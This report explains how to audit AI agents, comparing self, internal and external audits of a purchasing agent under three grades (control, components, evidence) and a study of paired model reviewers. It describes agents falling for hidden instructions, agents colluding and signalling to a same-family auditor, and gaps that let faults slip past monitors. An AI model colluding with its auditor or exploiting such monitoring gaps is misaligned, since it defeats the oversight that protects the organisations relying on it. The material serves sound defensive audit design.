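*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. One fresh review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7 per cent), whereas two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7 per cent). But on the 145 errors that allowed a comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the Claude pair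 because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, the same difficulty that left CrossAudit's vendor comparison inconclusive. The study was also small, and software decided whether a review had found an error, without a person checking.

Hossain's figures suggest that a weak model would repeat fewer of a strong model's errors than a second strong model would, but would leave a person far more disagreements to settle. If the strong model errs on 8 per cent of cases, a second strong model would repeat the error in about 48 cases per 1,000, and a weak model that errs on 34 per cent would do so in about 36. But the two strong models would disagree on about 65 cases per 1,000, while the strong and weak models would disagree on about 350.

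### The purchasing agent under three audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander compare three ways of auditing the agent. The brackets give the grades for control, components and evidence.

- In the self-audit (0, 0, 0), the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions.
- In the internal audit (1, 0, 1), the organisation's audit team repeats the matching with a second agent of the same model family and with the same tools. It works from the provider's logs.
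- In the external audit (2, 3, 3), an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and with fixed code. The agent under audit runs in a sealed environment with remote attestation, signs each use of a tool and writes to a log that an outsider witnesses.

The table shows the chance that each audit finds and reports a fault after the agent has missed it or, for the log, after an employee has rewritten it.

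| Fault | Self-audit | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Altered invoice | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Rewritten log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Collusion | Does not arise | 0% | 77.3% |
| Overall grade | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the agent has fallen for 100 hidden instructions. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 of them would also fool any other agent of the same family, including the internal auditor's. That agent finds 9.9 of the remaining ten, and the internal audit team reports 60 per cent of those, or 5.9. For the external audit, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that only five of the 100 would fool both the purchasing agent and the outside firm's model. The model finds 85.9 of the other 95, and the firm reports 90 per cent of those, or 77.3.

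**Altered invoice.** The internal auditor's agent does no better here than with the hidden instruction. The external firm's fixed code finds every case because the second invoice claims a delivery already matched to the first. The missing 10 per cent are cases that the firm does not report. The code must contain the right rule, however, and would miss every case if it looked for duplicates only among invoices with the same bank account.

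In the internal audit, the employee can rewrite the provider's log without leaving a trace in it, but in the external audit the rewritten log no longer matches the witness's record.

**Collusion.** The internal auditor's agent shares a model and tools with the agent under audit, so the two can signal to each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that collusion leaves no usable trace without a tamper-evident log, so the internal audit has a 0 per cent chance of exposing it. The external audit removes the shared vendor and tools, and has a 77.3 per cent chance of exposing agents that coordinate by some other route.

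If a regulator appointed and paid the external firm, the control grade would rise to 3, and Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the firm would then report everything it found. The figures would become 85.9 per cent for the hidden instruction and collusion and 100 per cent for the other two.

### What the percentages depend on

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all of these percentages from values they assumed, and they warn against quoting them as detection rates for any real system. The internal audit's 5.9 per cent ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent when the share of faults that fool both agents varies from 80 to 95 per cent and the share of findings the team reports varies from 40 to 80 per cent. Its zero for the rewritten log depends instead on the assumption that the log is the only evidence, so a team that found the deleted exception in an old email would do better.

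The external audit's 77.3 per cent is the less believable figure. The assumption that only five faults in 100 fool both sides comes from an engineering standard for safety equipment with diverse electronics, whereas Kohli's panel implies about 46 in 100 for models from different vendors. With that value, the external audit would report 45.8 per cent of the hidden instructions, and with the correlation of 0.56 between the three newest models, about 36 per cent. On the other hand, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that fixed code never helps against a hidden instruction, but if the supplier had sent 50 laptops and invoiced 60, code that compared the two numbers would have flagged the difference whatever the delivery note contained.

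The calculation also covers only what the second agent finds, so the 5.9 per cent is not an estimate for an audit team that opens some of the boxes itself. It leaves out false flags too, which can make a second check worse than none. Suppose an agent approves 1,000 invoices, ten of them faulty, and a second agent with the same blind spots holds up 50 sound invoices and none of the faulty ones. The share of faulty invoices among those that go through rises from 1.0 to 1.05 per cent, and staff have to placate 50 suppliers.

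Even so, the calculation raises the question of how to spend an audit budget. An outside firm that ran the agent's own model on witnessed logs (2, 0, 2) would report 8.9 per cent of the hidden instructions. An internal team with different models, fixed code and attested records (1, 3, 3) would report 51.6 per cent, nearly six times as many, although it answers to the same managers as before. This advantage depends on the team's freedom to report. If managers let it report only one finding in ten, its figure would be 8.6 per cent, slightly less than the outside firm's.

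Ghanem and Al-Bander also used their model to test the lowest-grade rule on all 64 possible combinations of grades. They rescaled each overall grade and compared it with how well the audit coped with the worst of the four faults. The lowest grade overstated the protection in 26.6 per cent of combinations, and an average overstated it in 92.2 per cent. Multiplying the three grades overstated it less often (15.6 per cent) but understated it more often. The lowest grade can also rank two audits in the wrong order. The internal team above gets a 1 and reports at least 51.6 per cent of every kind of fault, while an audit with a 2 on every scale reports only 45.8 per cent of three kinds. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a 2 on every scale as the minimum for high-risk uses, though they call their minimums placeholders. A buyer or a parliament would learn more from the three grades than from the single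 one.

### What a record covers

The evidence scale grades a record's integrity but not its coverage. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Certisyn, a verification company that applied the protocol to its own archive of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the company's tool had stored exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit, so it had probably cut off the rest. A hash of such a file would pass every check on a signed log but would be evidence only about the beginning of the page.

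The protocol therefore requires a declared scope for every record that an opinion depends on:

- whether the reading finished
- which population the record came from
- what the reader left out, and why

If a record has no declared scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. The auditor reports the share of records with a declared scope separately, rather than treating scope as a fourth grade, because a record's completeness does not establish whether it is genuine.

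Suppose the school authority makes 4,000 purchases a year, and the software that connects the agent to the accounts returns only the first 1,000. The agent matches those correctly and signs its log. If the auditor's fixed code reads the accounts through the same connection, it will confirm all 1,000 matches and miss the other 3,000. Under the protocol, the shared connection would lower the components grade, and the declared scope would reveal the gap if whoever wrote it knew about the limit. An auditor can check for such a gap independently by comparing the number of purchases in the log with the number of payments that left the authority's bank account.

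### Public auditors on the three scales

Ghanem and Al-Bander write that auditors who score 3 for control barely exist. That seems too pessimistic for government systems, because national audit offices such as those of the Netherlands and Canada come close to meeting the definition. The inspector general for the US tax service and the Dutch justice inspectorate are harder to classify, because each is part of the ministry responsible for the body it examines.

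The control scale records formal relationships, which can differ from how people work. PwC would have scored a 2 for its review during Robodebt, although in practice it was not independent of the department that hired it. The Dutch inspectorate might have scored lower, yet it found the swapped formulas.

An audit office can reach a 3 on shared components for any check that it can write as fixed code, if it draws the data directly from the source. This is harder when the check needs a language model, because the office buys from the same few vendors as everybody else. According to a manual from Brazil's audit court, TCU (2025), its assistant ChatTCU used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With three vendors, the court could choose one that the auditee does not use. But TCU has also shared ChatTCU's source code more than 136 times, including with other Brazilian public bodies. If one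 of them built a purchasing agent on that code and the court audited it with ChatTCU, the two would share tools, and the components grade could not exceed 1 even if the models differed.

Most public auditors would lose marks on evidence, because they cannot raise that grade after they arrive. The operator has to install signed and witnessed logs before the period under audit begins, and current guidance seldom asks for them. The UK Government's toolkit, for example, suggests that project teams log what an AI system does and preserve material for forensic and legal review, but it does not mention protection against later changes. A national audit office that brought its own code and another vendor's model to such a system would be graded (3, 3, 1). By Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures, it would report every altered invoice, none of the rewritten logs and 85.9 per cent of the hidden instructions.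 That last figure falls to 50.9 per cent with the correlation from Kohli's panel.

The office could fix much of this with few resources by acting as the witness itself. If 200 public bodies ran purchasing agents that signed their records, each could send the office the latest hash of its log every hour. The evidence grade would then be 2, and an employee who wanted to delete an exception would have less than an hour to do it. Only an evidence grade of 3 would stop a provider from inventing records before signing them. Ghanem and Al-Bander did not include that fault among their four, and they say adding it would reduce the worst-case figure to zero for every audit with an evidence grade below 3.
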